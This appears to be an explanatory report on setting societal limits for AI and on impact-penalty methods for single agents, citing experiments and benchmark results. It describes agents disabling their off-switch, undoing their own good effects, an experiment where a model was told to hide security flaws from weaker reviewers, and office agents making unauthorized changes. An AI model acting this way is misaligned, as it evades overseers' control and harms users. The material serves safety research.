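Earth-system scientists place a planetary boundary at the low end of the range where a threshold might lie, without subtracting the benefits of activities such as burning coal. Thomä and Caldecott instead define a Silicon Boundary by subtracting AI's benefits from its harms, so it marks the point where the two are equal.

Suppose that an amount *x* of AI use brings society benefits worth 10*x* and does harm worth *x*². The two are equal at *x* = 10, where society is no better off than without AI. The best level is *x* = 5, where benefits of 50 exceed harms of 25 by the widest margin. A boundary at the break-even point would therefore permit twice the best amount of AI use. Suppose also that the threshold for some drastic change lies between 4 and 12, with every value equally likely. The method used for the climate would set the boundary at 4, the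 low end of that range. At the break-even point, there would be a 75 percent chance that society had already passed the threshold.

A careful economist would count that danger as a further cost, which would lower the break-even point. But someone would then have to put a price on an event such as the collapse of a democracy, and the position of the boundary would depend heavily on that price.

A break-even boundary also rises whenever AI becomes more useful. If the benefits doubled to 20*x*, the boundary would rise from 10 to 20, even though AI was just as harmful as before. A benefit in one area, such as a new cancer drug, would therefore allow more harm in another, such as propaganda.

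Comparing harms with benefits one boundary at a time would bring back the weakness of project reviews. If each of 45 harms were half as large as AI's total benefits, each would pass its own comparison, but together they would be 22.5 times as large as the benefits.

On another web page, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group also describes a boundary as the point where AI "begins to erode" something society needs, such as trust or working institutions. This definition is closer to that of a planetary boundary, but it can give a very different number. In the example above, harm begins as soon as AI is used, so the boundary would be zero instead of 10. The researchers will have to choose between the two definitions, or decide how much erosion is tolerable, before they can publish numbers.

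A limit that ignored AI's benefits would have little chance of adoption, which is a reason to consider them when setting a boundary. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) gives the safe operating space a lower limit as well as an upper one. Below the lower limit, society forgoes benefits and wastes money on unused data centers. Still, it would be clearer to set the boundary by risk alone and let governments weigh the benefits openly when they decide how strictly to enforce it. Rockström and colleagues divided the work roughly this way.

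### A floor as well as a ceiling

The British economist Kate Raworth drew the Doughnut in 2012, in a paper for the charity Oxfam. Its outer ring is the ecological ceiling, made up of the nine planetary boundaries. The inner ring is a social foundation of things that everyone needs, such as food, health care, education, work and a political voice. People who lack any of these fall into the hole in the middle. Raworth calls the area between the rings the safe and just space for humanity. A 2018 study of about 150 countries found none in that space, as none met its people's basic needs with a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain.

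In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose using the Doughnut to guide AI. They argue that people can't align AI with human values while the economy's goal is endless growth, because companies will build AI to serve that goal. Their remedies include capping resource use, which could extend to budgets for computing power, and favoring AI tools over autonomous agents.

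In a hypothetical scenario that illustrates the idea, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, but its benefits are spread unevenly, so employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. More precise farming reduces land clearing and fertilizer pollution, while data centers use more water and emit more CO2. These effects are assumptions chosen to show how the diagram works, and a more optimistic researcher could assume that employment would rise.

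The scenario is still useful, because O'Neill and colleagues do not let the six improvements offset the five setbacks. They want "satisficing", meaning that several minimum standards are met at once instead of any one goal being pushed to the extreme. For example, a society might set a minimum score of 50 for both health and social cohesion, then choose between two plans for using AI. The first would bring health to 95 and cohesion to 35, and the second would bring health to 70 and cohesion to 52. The first plan has the higher total, 130 points against 122, but only the second meets both standards. A break-even boundary would allow the first plan's trade-off, which satisficing rules out.

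Satisficing helps less when no available plan meets every standard, as is the case today. People then have to decide which shortfall to accept, and the Doughnut doesn't rank them. O'Neill and colleagues also find it harder to imagine a catastrophe like the paperclip maximizer from an AI asked to make sure everyone has enough. That may be too hopeful, because a powerful system told to guarantee that everyone's needs are met could still take control of the economy to stop anyone from interfering.

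The political objection to Raworth's Doughnut is that its full program would replace an economy built on growth. The economist Branko Milanović has argued that her vision requires people to become indifferent to wealth and status, as if by magic. A cap on AI does not require such a change, since governments capped ozone-depleting gases without changing the economic system. The harder problem with using the Doughnut to limit AI is that it measures the condition of society without identifying the cause. Unemployment, for example, can rise because of AI, a recession or a war.

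### Three candidates for a control variable

To set a social boundary, researchers would need a quantity they can measure, attribute to AI, add up across many systems and link to a threshold. The table applies these tests to three plausible candidates.

| Candidate | Can people measure it? | Can they attribute it to AI? | Does it add up across systems? | Is there a known threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
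| Labor's share of income | Yes, with some distortion | Only through disputed models | No, only the total is visible | Only in economic models |
| AI's share of online text | Roughly | Yes, but rarely to one company | Yes, though some text matters far more | No |
| Share of important decisions made without a person | Only where organizations keep records | Yes | Yes, once somebody weights the decisions | No |

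**Labor's share of income** is the part of national income that goes to people for their work instead of to the owners of capital. It should fall if AI replaced workers on a large scale. The International Labour Organization estimated it at 52.4 percent for the world in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. Even for this well-established statistic, statisticians have to guess how much of a shopkeeper's income is wages and how much is profit. Economists traced about a third of an earlier decline in the US figure to the way statisticians had split such incomes.

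The greater difficulty is determining how much of any decline in labor's share AI caused. That share was already falling before chatbots existed, and economists also blame offshoring and the market power of large companies. To isolate AI's effect, they would have to estimate what the share would have been without it.

O'Neill and colleagues do cite a theory of where a threshold could come from. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines take over all work within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. Then, before automation is complete, so many workers compete for the remaining tasks that wages collapse. If the model is right, wage data would be falsely reassuring until shortly before the collapse.

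Labor's share also leaves out much of what people value. A country could live well with a low labor share if all its citizens owned shares in AI companies, and a job provides more than income. For 417 occupations, O'Neill and colleagues compared surveys of job satisfaction and meaning with estimates of how easily machines could do the work. By estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation were clearly less satisfying. By estimates from 2023, they were slightly more satisfying, although exposure explained only about 1 percent of the differences between jobs. AI now seems to threaten rewarding jobs about as much as tedious ones, and income statistics would not measure the loss of rewarding work.

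**AI's share of online text** comes closer to measuring AI's own activity, but the figure depends on what counts as an AI-written page. Ahrefs, a web-marketing company, ran a detector on 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent were written entirely by AI. A regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the state of the web depending on which figure it used.

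Detectors also make mistakes. If *p* is the true share of AI text, *s* the fraction of it that a detector catches and *f* the fraction of human text that it wrongly flags, then

measured share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can work backward to *p*. But each new model writes differently, so the error rates change. Suppose AI writes half of all text and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing. If the detector used to catch 90 percent of AI text but now catches only 60 percent, it will flag 32.5 percent of all text. An analyst using the old error rates would conclude that AI wrote about 32 percent, and might report that the problem was shrinking.

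Word count is a poor measure of AI text's influence, because one widely read false report matters more than a million unread pages. Weighting text by its number of readers would require data that social media companies mostly don't share. Also, no one has found a proportion of AI text at which public debate breaks down.

**The share of important decisions made without a person** is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Organizations could count decisions on loans, benefits, hiring or bail, because their records would show which system made each one. European data protection law already has special rules for purely automated decisions with serious effects. But a person's formal approval may mean little. A clerk who has to sign off 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as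 an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even if a bank employee gives the final answer.

The decisions also need weights, because refusing a phone contract is much less serious than refusing parole. The most promising threshold is the point at which people can no longer resume the work themselves. Once an office has dismissed its experienced staff and nobody remembers how to judge a case, returning to human decisions may take years. An agency could test this by switching off its AI for a week and counting how many cases its staff completed properly. This would measure how easily people could reverse automation, which may be a better control variable than the share of automated decisions.

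### Experiments on social tipping points

None of these candidates has a known threshold in a real society, but experiments show that groups of people can have one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. The partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

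The researchers then planted people in the groups who always typed a different name. They ran the groups in five pairs, with this committed minority below 25 percent of one group and at or above 25 percent of the other. Minorities of up to 21 percent failed, and by the last round only 6 percent of the other members, on average, were using the new name. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent won over 72 to 100 percent of the others, and one of 31 percent converted everyone. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

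The researchers' model shows why one person can matter so much. People in it choose the name that has served them best in their last 12 or so encounters, so they switch after meeting the new name at least seven times out of 12. If the minority makes up 20 percent of the group, the chance of this is about 0.4 percent. At 25 percent it is about 1.4 percent, more than three times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common and so raises the chance for everybody else, but the change sustains itself only above the tipping point. Below it, converts drift back before they can persuade others.

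In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three models from Meta's Llama family. In the standard version, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and each picked one of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. They remembered their last five encounters, and their instructions didn't mention a wider group. Each of the four populations still settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds.

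The agents also developed preferences together that they didn't have alone. When a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory had to choose between Q and M, it picked each about half the time. After two failed encounters, however, one history led it to choose M 85 percent of the time, while the same history with the letters swapped led it to choose Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many encounters, this asymmetry pushed the population toward M. A test of a single agent's first choice would have found no bias, which is direct evidence that approving systems one at a time can miss effects that emerge when they interact.

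The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2 percent) was enough. Llama 2 agents switched only when 67 percent of the population was committed to the alternative. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favored letter without any committed agents. Differences in memory length may explain part of this variation, because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory than the others, and Centola and colleagues' model predicts that shorter memories make a group easier to tip.

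The effect seems to persist in larger populations. *Indirect tipping* (2026) covers populations of 100 to 10,000 AI agents and finds that, as the population grows, the critical share settles near the value a mathematical model predicts.

These experiments show that a social system can have a threshold, but not what the threshold would be for a whole society. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal value. Their subjects had no attachment to the name they were using and could be paired with anyone in the group, whereas people outside the experiment have loyalties and mostly talk to those they know. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work showing that the critical share depends on how people meet in groups, and a warning that language models are still unreliable stand-ins for people. Experimenters could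 also run ten groups and watch some of them tip, which nobody can do with a country.

The findings apply most directly to online communities, where AI agents could themselves be the committed minority. One operator can run many accounts that post without rest and never change position. If a forum had 300 human members and its tipping point really were 25 percent, 100 such accounts would be enough to reach it. A worldwide limit on AI accounts would not prevent this, because they could be rare overall and still make up a quarter of one forum. The useful limit would be local, as it is for airborne particles over South Asia.

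### No Holocene for society

Critics of social boundaries can object that society has no steady reference period like the Holocene. Around 1900, roughly 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. A boundary set near the earlier figure would have blocked much of the rise in living standards since. People also disagree about which decade had the right amount of trust, equality or religion, much more than they disagree about the right amount of ozone.

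The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group accepts part of this objection. Its researchers write that social thresholds can move and differ between societies, since better regulation, education and institutions let people absorb more AI safely. That is plausible, but it makes a boundary hard to enforce, because a company accused of exceeding it could always reply that society would adapt and the limit would move.

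The Doughnut offers one way to set limits without a historical baseline, because its social floor is based on what people need rather than how they used to live. A country can assess whether its courts hear cases fairly and whether voters can remove a government, without deciding that any past year was ideal. This works for minimum standards, although people will still disagree about how high to set them and how much of any decline AI has caused.

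Thomä and Caldecott argue for caution despite the uncertainty. They say that unsettled science doesn't mean the boundaries don't exist, and that waiting to find out could be disastrous if some crossings are irreversible. Their point about irreversible harm is strong, but caution alone can't produce a number. It helped to set the CO2 boundary because scientists had a range for the danger zone and could choose its low end. Nobody has such a range for AI's effect on trust or democracy. Caution can also do harm, as the researchers' own lower edge implies, if a limit set too low delays a useful medicine.

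Caution gives clearer guidance about which uses of AI to restrict first. A city that replaces its bus timetable software can switch back next month, but a government may be unable to reverse a decision to dismiss its tax inspectors or to let AI agents run on a network that nobody can shut down. A rule against steps that may be irreversible would need no baseline or agreed threshold. It would leave people able to reduce AI's total effect on society later, though it would not cap that effect.

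## How the impact of a single AI agent can be penalised

Developers could also make an AI agent itself cautious about irreversible steps through impact regularization, which penalizes unnecessary changes to the world. With this approach, nobody has to list everything the agent should leave alone. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room wants it to avoid the vases on the way, but may not think to say so.

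### The low-impact objective

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an AI should maximize

U = u − μR.

The term *u* is the AI's score for its task, such as making paperclips. *R* measures the AI's impact on the rest of the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact counts against that score.

The task score, *u*, needs an upper limit. Suppose every paperclip adds one point to *u*, with no limit. Seizing the world's steel industry might add a million points in penalties, but the AI's total score would still rise once it had made a million and one extra paperclips. If *u* can never exceed 100, no plan is worth a penalty of more than 100. Armstrong and Levinstein also want it to be fairly easy to score close to the limit, so that the AI gains little from extreme measures.

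To measure its impact, an AI needs a baseline to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never starts. In their design, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Because the signal could fail, the AI can assign probabilities to what would happen if it did.

Physically, the two worlds differ in almost every atom, because even small disturbances spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world coarsely, with millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI doesn't have to measure the variables, only to estimate how likely each combination of values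 is. If *V* stands for one such combination, *X* for the AI starting and ¬*X* for the signal failing, then

R = the largest value, over all *V*, of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |.

Using probabilities keeps unpredictable, chaotic effects from counting as impact. For example, an AI that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits might swing a very close election. But if the AI couldn't have predicted this, the estimated probabilities hardly change and *R* stays low.

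The formula has a flaw. Suppose 1,000 combinations are equally likely without the AI, and the AI replaces them with 1,000 different ones, also equally likely. The probability of each combination changes by only 0.001, so *R* is 0.001 even though the world is certain to be different. With billions of variables, *R* would be far smaller. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

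### Why the weight is hard to set

The obvious way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Suppose the AI has a careful plan with *u* = 50 and *R* = 10, and a plan to take over the world with *u* = 100 and *R* = 15. Doing nothing scores zero. If μ is above 6.7, both plans score less than zero and the AI does nothing. If μ is below 6.7, the takeover scores highest, so no value of μ leads the AI to choose the careful plan. If the takeover had an *R* of 100 instead, the AI would choose the careful plan for any μ between about 0.6 and 5. A setting that is both safe and useful therefore exists only if the impact measure gives dangerous plans a high enough *R* compared with useful ones,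 and nobody can check this for plans nobody has thought of.

An impact penalty may have no safe setting for an AI that people pay attention to. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news that the AI had done something could by itself affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can foresee this, every useful action has a large impact.

### Two measures that researchers built and tested

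Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on how far the agent had moved the world from a baseline. They ran most of their tests in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds laid out like a board game.

A simple penalty would check whether the agent could still return the world to its baseline state. But an agent that had broken one vase would already have incurred the maximum penalty, and could break a hundred more for free. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, solved this by counting how many possible states of the world the agent puts out of reach. If *x* is the current state and *b* the baseline state, then

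penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *s*. The reachability of *s* is γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and an unreachable one scores 0. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty rises.

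Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never pursues, and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale.

Here *R* is the ordinary task reward, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could earn for extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, λ plays the role of μ, and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. The reasoning is that breaking a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the agent's designers intended but failed to write down. The extra goals can be random, and in one gridworld five random goals were enough to stop the agent from causing the side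 effect.

This penalty counts gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. An agent can achieve nothing after people switch it off, so disabling the off-switch increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and in Turner and colleagues' tests, agents with such a penalty disabled the switch.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure, as a simplified version of one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds shows. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break at the end of the first turn unless the agent lifts it off. The agent earns a reward for doing so, and the game lasts ten turns.

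The vase can be on the belt, on the floor or broken. The agent can reach all three states while the vase is intact, but only one once it is broken. Suppose the penalty counts any change in the share of reachable states, up or down, and ignores how many steps it takes to reach them. Then an intact vase and a broken one differ by 2/3. The table adds up the penalties over ten turns for three plans and three baselines.

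| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the vase and leave it on the floor | 0 | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| Lift it, put it back on the next turn and let it break | 5.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Do nothing | 6.67 | 0 | 0 |

The **starting-state** baseline is the world as the agent found it, with the vase intact. Leaving the vase on the floor incurs no penalty, so the agent behaves well. But suppose the belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the agent's task has nothing to do with it. The numbers stay the same, with "eaten" in place of "broken". Doing nothing now incurs a penalty of 6.67 and taking the sushi off the belt incurs none, so the agent takes it.

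The **inaction** baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The agent now leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. In the vase example, though, the baseline contains a broken vase, so the agent is penalised 2/3 on every turn that the vase is intact. It therefore scores highest by lifting the vase, collecting its reward and then putting the vase back so that it breaks, which researchers call offsetting.

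The **stepwise inaction** baseline compares the later consequences of each action only with those of doing nothing on that turn. Lifting the vase incurs a single penalty of 2/3. Leaving it on the floor adds no further penalty, while putting it back adds another 2/3 because the vase would then break. The agent saves the vase and leaves the sushi alone.

Krakovna and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions of these measures led it to put the vase back, but relative reachability did not if it counted only losses and ignored the number of steps. With the stepwise baseline, the agent passed, under both measures, every test with reported results.

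Turner and colleagues' full method also passed all five of their own tests, which included avoiding a person and not wedging a crate into a corner. An agent without a penalty failed three. The penalized agent never reached the goal if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the game, after which the agent could pursue none of its extra goals, so the penalty equaled the scale and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. Armstrong and Levinstein had feared a sudden jump like this, although here the agent went from useful work to none as λ passed 1.

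### SafeLife

A gridworld with one vase is easy to understand but provides little evidence about messier settings. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. Small disturbances can spread chaotically. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward gives it no incentive to spare the green patterns nearby.

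*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. A small neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the single extra goal was to maximise that number, so the goal was not chosen by hand. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

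| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns in a static world | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results were good for 2020, because many people had expected any reduction in side effects to lower reward, but they were uneven. In further runs on the first task, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. The researchers mostly tested agents in the worlds where the agents had trained, and side effects tended to increase as the number of different worlds grew. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

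A much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation on two of the static tasks. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. This again shows the weakness of comparing the world with its starting state, since the world kept changing whatever the agent did.

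### A penalty that adjusts itself

Researchers have since adapted the approach to agents built on large language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that changes as the agent works. A strong model proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One option is a safe default, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Several weaker models, called overseers, also score every option. The penalty for an action *a* is

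Δ(a) = Σ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default) |,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ. It then learns whether the action did harm (ℓ = 1) or not (ℓ = 0), and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

The operator chooses α, the tolerated rate of harm, and η, which scales the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, so λ stays level overall when one action in 20 is harmful, the tolerated rate of 5 percent.

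The researchers prove that after *T* actions

average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always picks the default. The proof assumes that the default never does harm. Once λ passes λ̄, harm therefore stops and λ falls again. Every harmful action pushes λ up, so a limit on how far λ can rise is also a limit on how often harm can occur. If λ̄ were 3 and λ₀ were 0, the extra term would be 11/*T*, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

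Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark for coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The quickest solution was always clean and served as the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

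The last column of the table was calculated for this report as a comparison. It gives the share of problems a system would solve if it ignored the reviewers and chose at random between the quickest and the most thorough solution, with the odds set so that it let through the same share of flaws.

| Setting | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
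| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws at or below the target in every setting tested except one, where it exceeded the target by only 0.3 percentage points. But it solved barely more problems than random choice would have, about two more out of 300 at α = 5 percent. The guarantee limits how often harm occurs, and it would hold even if the reviewers could not tell which solutions were flawed. Better reviewers would let the agent do more useful work within the same limit.

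Part of the problem may be that the penalty counts differences in either direction. A solution that every reviewer rates well above the default gets the same penalty as one rated equally far below it. That made sense for an agent that might gain power by disabling its off-switch, but it makes less sense for reviews of code.

Results were better in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or kill to get ahead. In one game, a 15 percent target reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. In another, a 10 percent target reduced the rate from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept about three-quarters of the reward.

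The researchers also compared the adjustable penalty with a fixed one in a gridworld where an agent crosses land that is full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. Both agents harmed animals on about 23 percent of steps, but the agent with the adjustable penalty earned a reward of 70, while the one with the fixed penalty earned 62. The fixed penalty made the agent too cautious in winter, when it once stood still for 33 turns.

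Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A 5 percent rate may be tolerable for minor bugs, but no later adjustment of λ can undo a disaster. The system also needs feedback fairly soon on whether each action did harm. This feedback can be delayed if the maximum delay is known, but many security flaws stay hidden for years.

### Permission instead of a baseline

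Language-model agents now send emails and edit records, so their side effects are no longer confined to games. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks and found at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of runs. For example, an agent might answer a customer's email as asked but also comment on a linked internal ticket. The share of runs with such changes ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of their tasks.

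The benchmark defines a side effect as any change that the user did not authorize, so it needs no baseline state. It compares the agent's actions with a list of permitted ones. This avoids the puzzles about vases and sushi, and an ordinary program can check the result. But somebody has to write the list for each task, and impact measures were supposed to save that work. An authorized action can also have an enormous impact.

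Other tools restrict agents from outside. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each action only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. POLAR applies the idea behind relative reachability as a firm rule, so nobody has to choose a penalty weight.

### Undoing good effects

Critics of impact regularization argue that an agent could cancel the benefits of its own work. *Low impact*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the global death rate where it would have been without the cure. Putting the vase back on the belt is a harmless version of the same behavior.

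The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the full penalty when it opens the door, so it has no reason to close it afterwards.

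Krakovna and others have suggested going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. An agent rewarded on every turn for an intact vase would not put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose the later rewards. Their objection still stands, and they conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

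Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, the stepwise baseline at almost every moment is a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. Engineers can choose a better default for a known task, such as staying in lane, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

### Effects that nobody can observe

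*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures work only in simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to know the state of the world. It proposes instead to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of 99 actions are very safe, regulators could allow 100. The proposal assumes that developers can rule out harmful single actions, which is doubtful because one email to the wrong customer can do damage.

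One reply to the objection is that an agent can work with estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI already does, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to do the same. The penalty depends on how an action changes the agent's beliefs about what remains possible. For example, if one of the extra goals is a working off-switch, and an action would lower the agent's estimate of the chance that the switch works from 99 to 90 percent, the penalty for that goal is 0.09.

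This makes the penalty computable, but the penalty is only as good as the agent's knowledge. An agent that doesn't know a chemical is poisonous would see no impact in releasing it. Arbital describes a similar worry, that an AI penalised only for foreseeable effects might be able to release poisons as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

Nayebi also avoids choosing a single μ. He ranks the agent's aims, with obedience at the top, the task at the bottom and low impact just above the task. The aims are weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on a higher aim. This strict priority makes the agent safer but can also prevent it from doing anything useful that registers as impact.

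### Useful work has an impact

People build AI to change things, and a penalty on all change discourages good effects along with bad ones. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), for example, penalizing favors that hurt an absent team cut the rate of such harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by exempting the effect that people want. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. The AI compares the world in which its own advice succeeds with the world in which a random pick happened to succeed, at odds of one in a thousand. Its owners' profit then doesn't count as impact, but anything else the AI does still counts. This works for narrow tasks with a clear result that could have happened by luck. It is much harder to apply to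 a cure for cancer, because a cure changes hospital budgets, pensions and the size of the population, and someone has to decide which of those changes to exempt.

Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure: sorting a plan's effects by size so that people can review the largest ones before the agent acts. People, rather than the measure, then judge which effects are good or bad. This requires the agent to wait for an answer, which current models don't do reliably. In the office tasks, models were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous cases.

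## Whether many low-impact agents have a low total impact

Even if an impact penalty keeps each agent's effect small, the total effect also depends on how many agents there are and whether their effects add up or offset each other.

### When small pushes add up

Suppose that each agent may shift some shared variable, such as the price of a stock, by at most 0.001, and that a total shift of 10 causes harm. If 10,000 agents all shift it by the maximum in the same direction, the total is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which is enough to cause harm. But if each agent is equally likely to push up or down, whatever the others do, most of the pushes cancel. The total is then typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of the harmful level.

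Real cases usually lie in between. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' pushes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. For *n* agents with pushes of size *e*,

typical total = *e* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ).

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical total for 10,000 agents | Agents needed for a typical total of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100,000 |
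| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

A test of two agents would probably fail to detect a correlation of 0.01, but that correlation cuts the number of agents needed by a factor of 1,000.

The correlations between AI models can be much higher than that. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios. They looked at the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between the stock's price and its true value. If these leftover trades had been independent across models, the variance of their average would have approached zero as more models were added. Instead, it could not fall below 0.010, about half the variance for a single model (0.021), which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

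More capable models behaved more alike in this test, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer agree more often when both are wrong. It also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

Copies of a single model should agree even more, because they run the same calculation. Given the same instructions and the same news, they differ only because of the randomness that developers build into the output. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and 16 language models named things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the experimenters rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent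 for two people. When they rewarded different answers, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

Telling agents to spread out helps only partly. Models spread out more when they had to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. Pairing different models also helped, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the number of major models at only three to five. Suppose that 10,000 agents run on four models in equal numbers, that copies of the same model always push in the same direction, and that different models push independently. The typical total impact is then still half of what a single model would produce.

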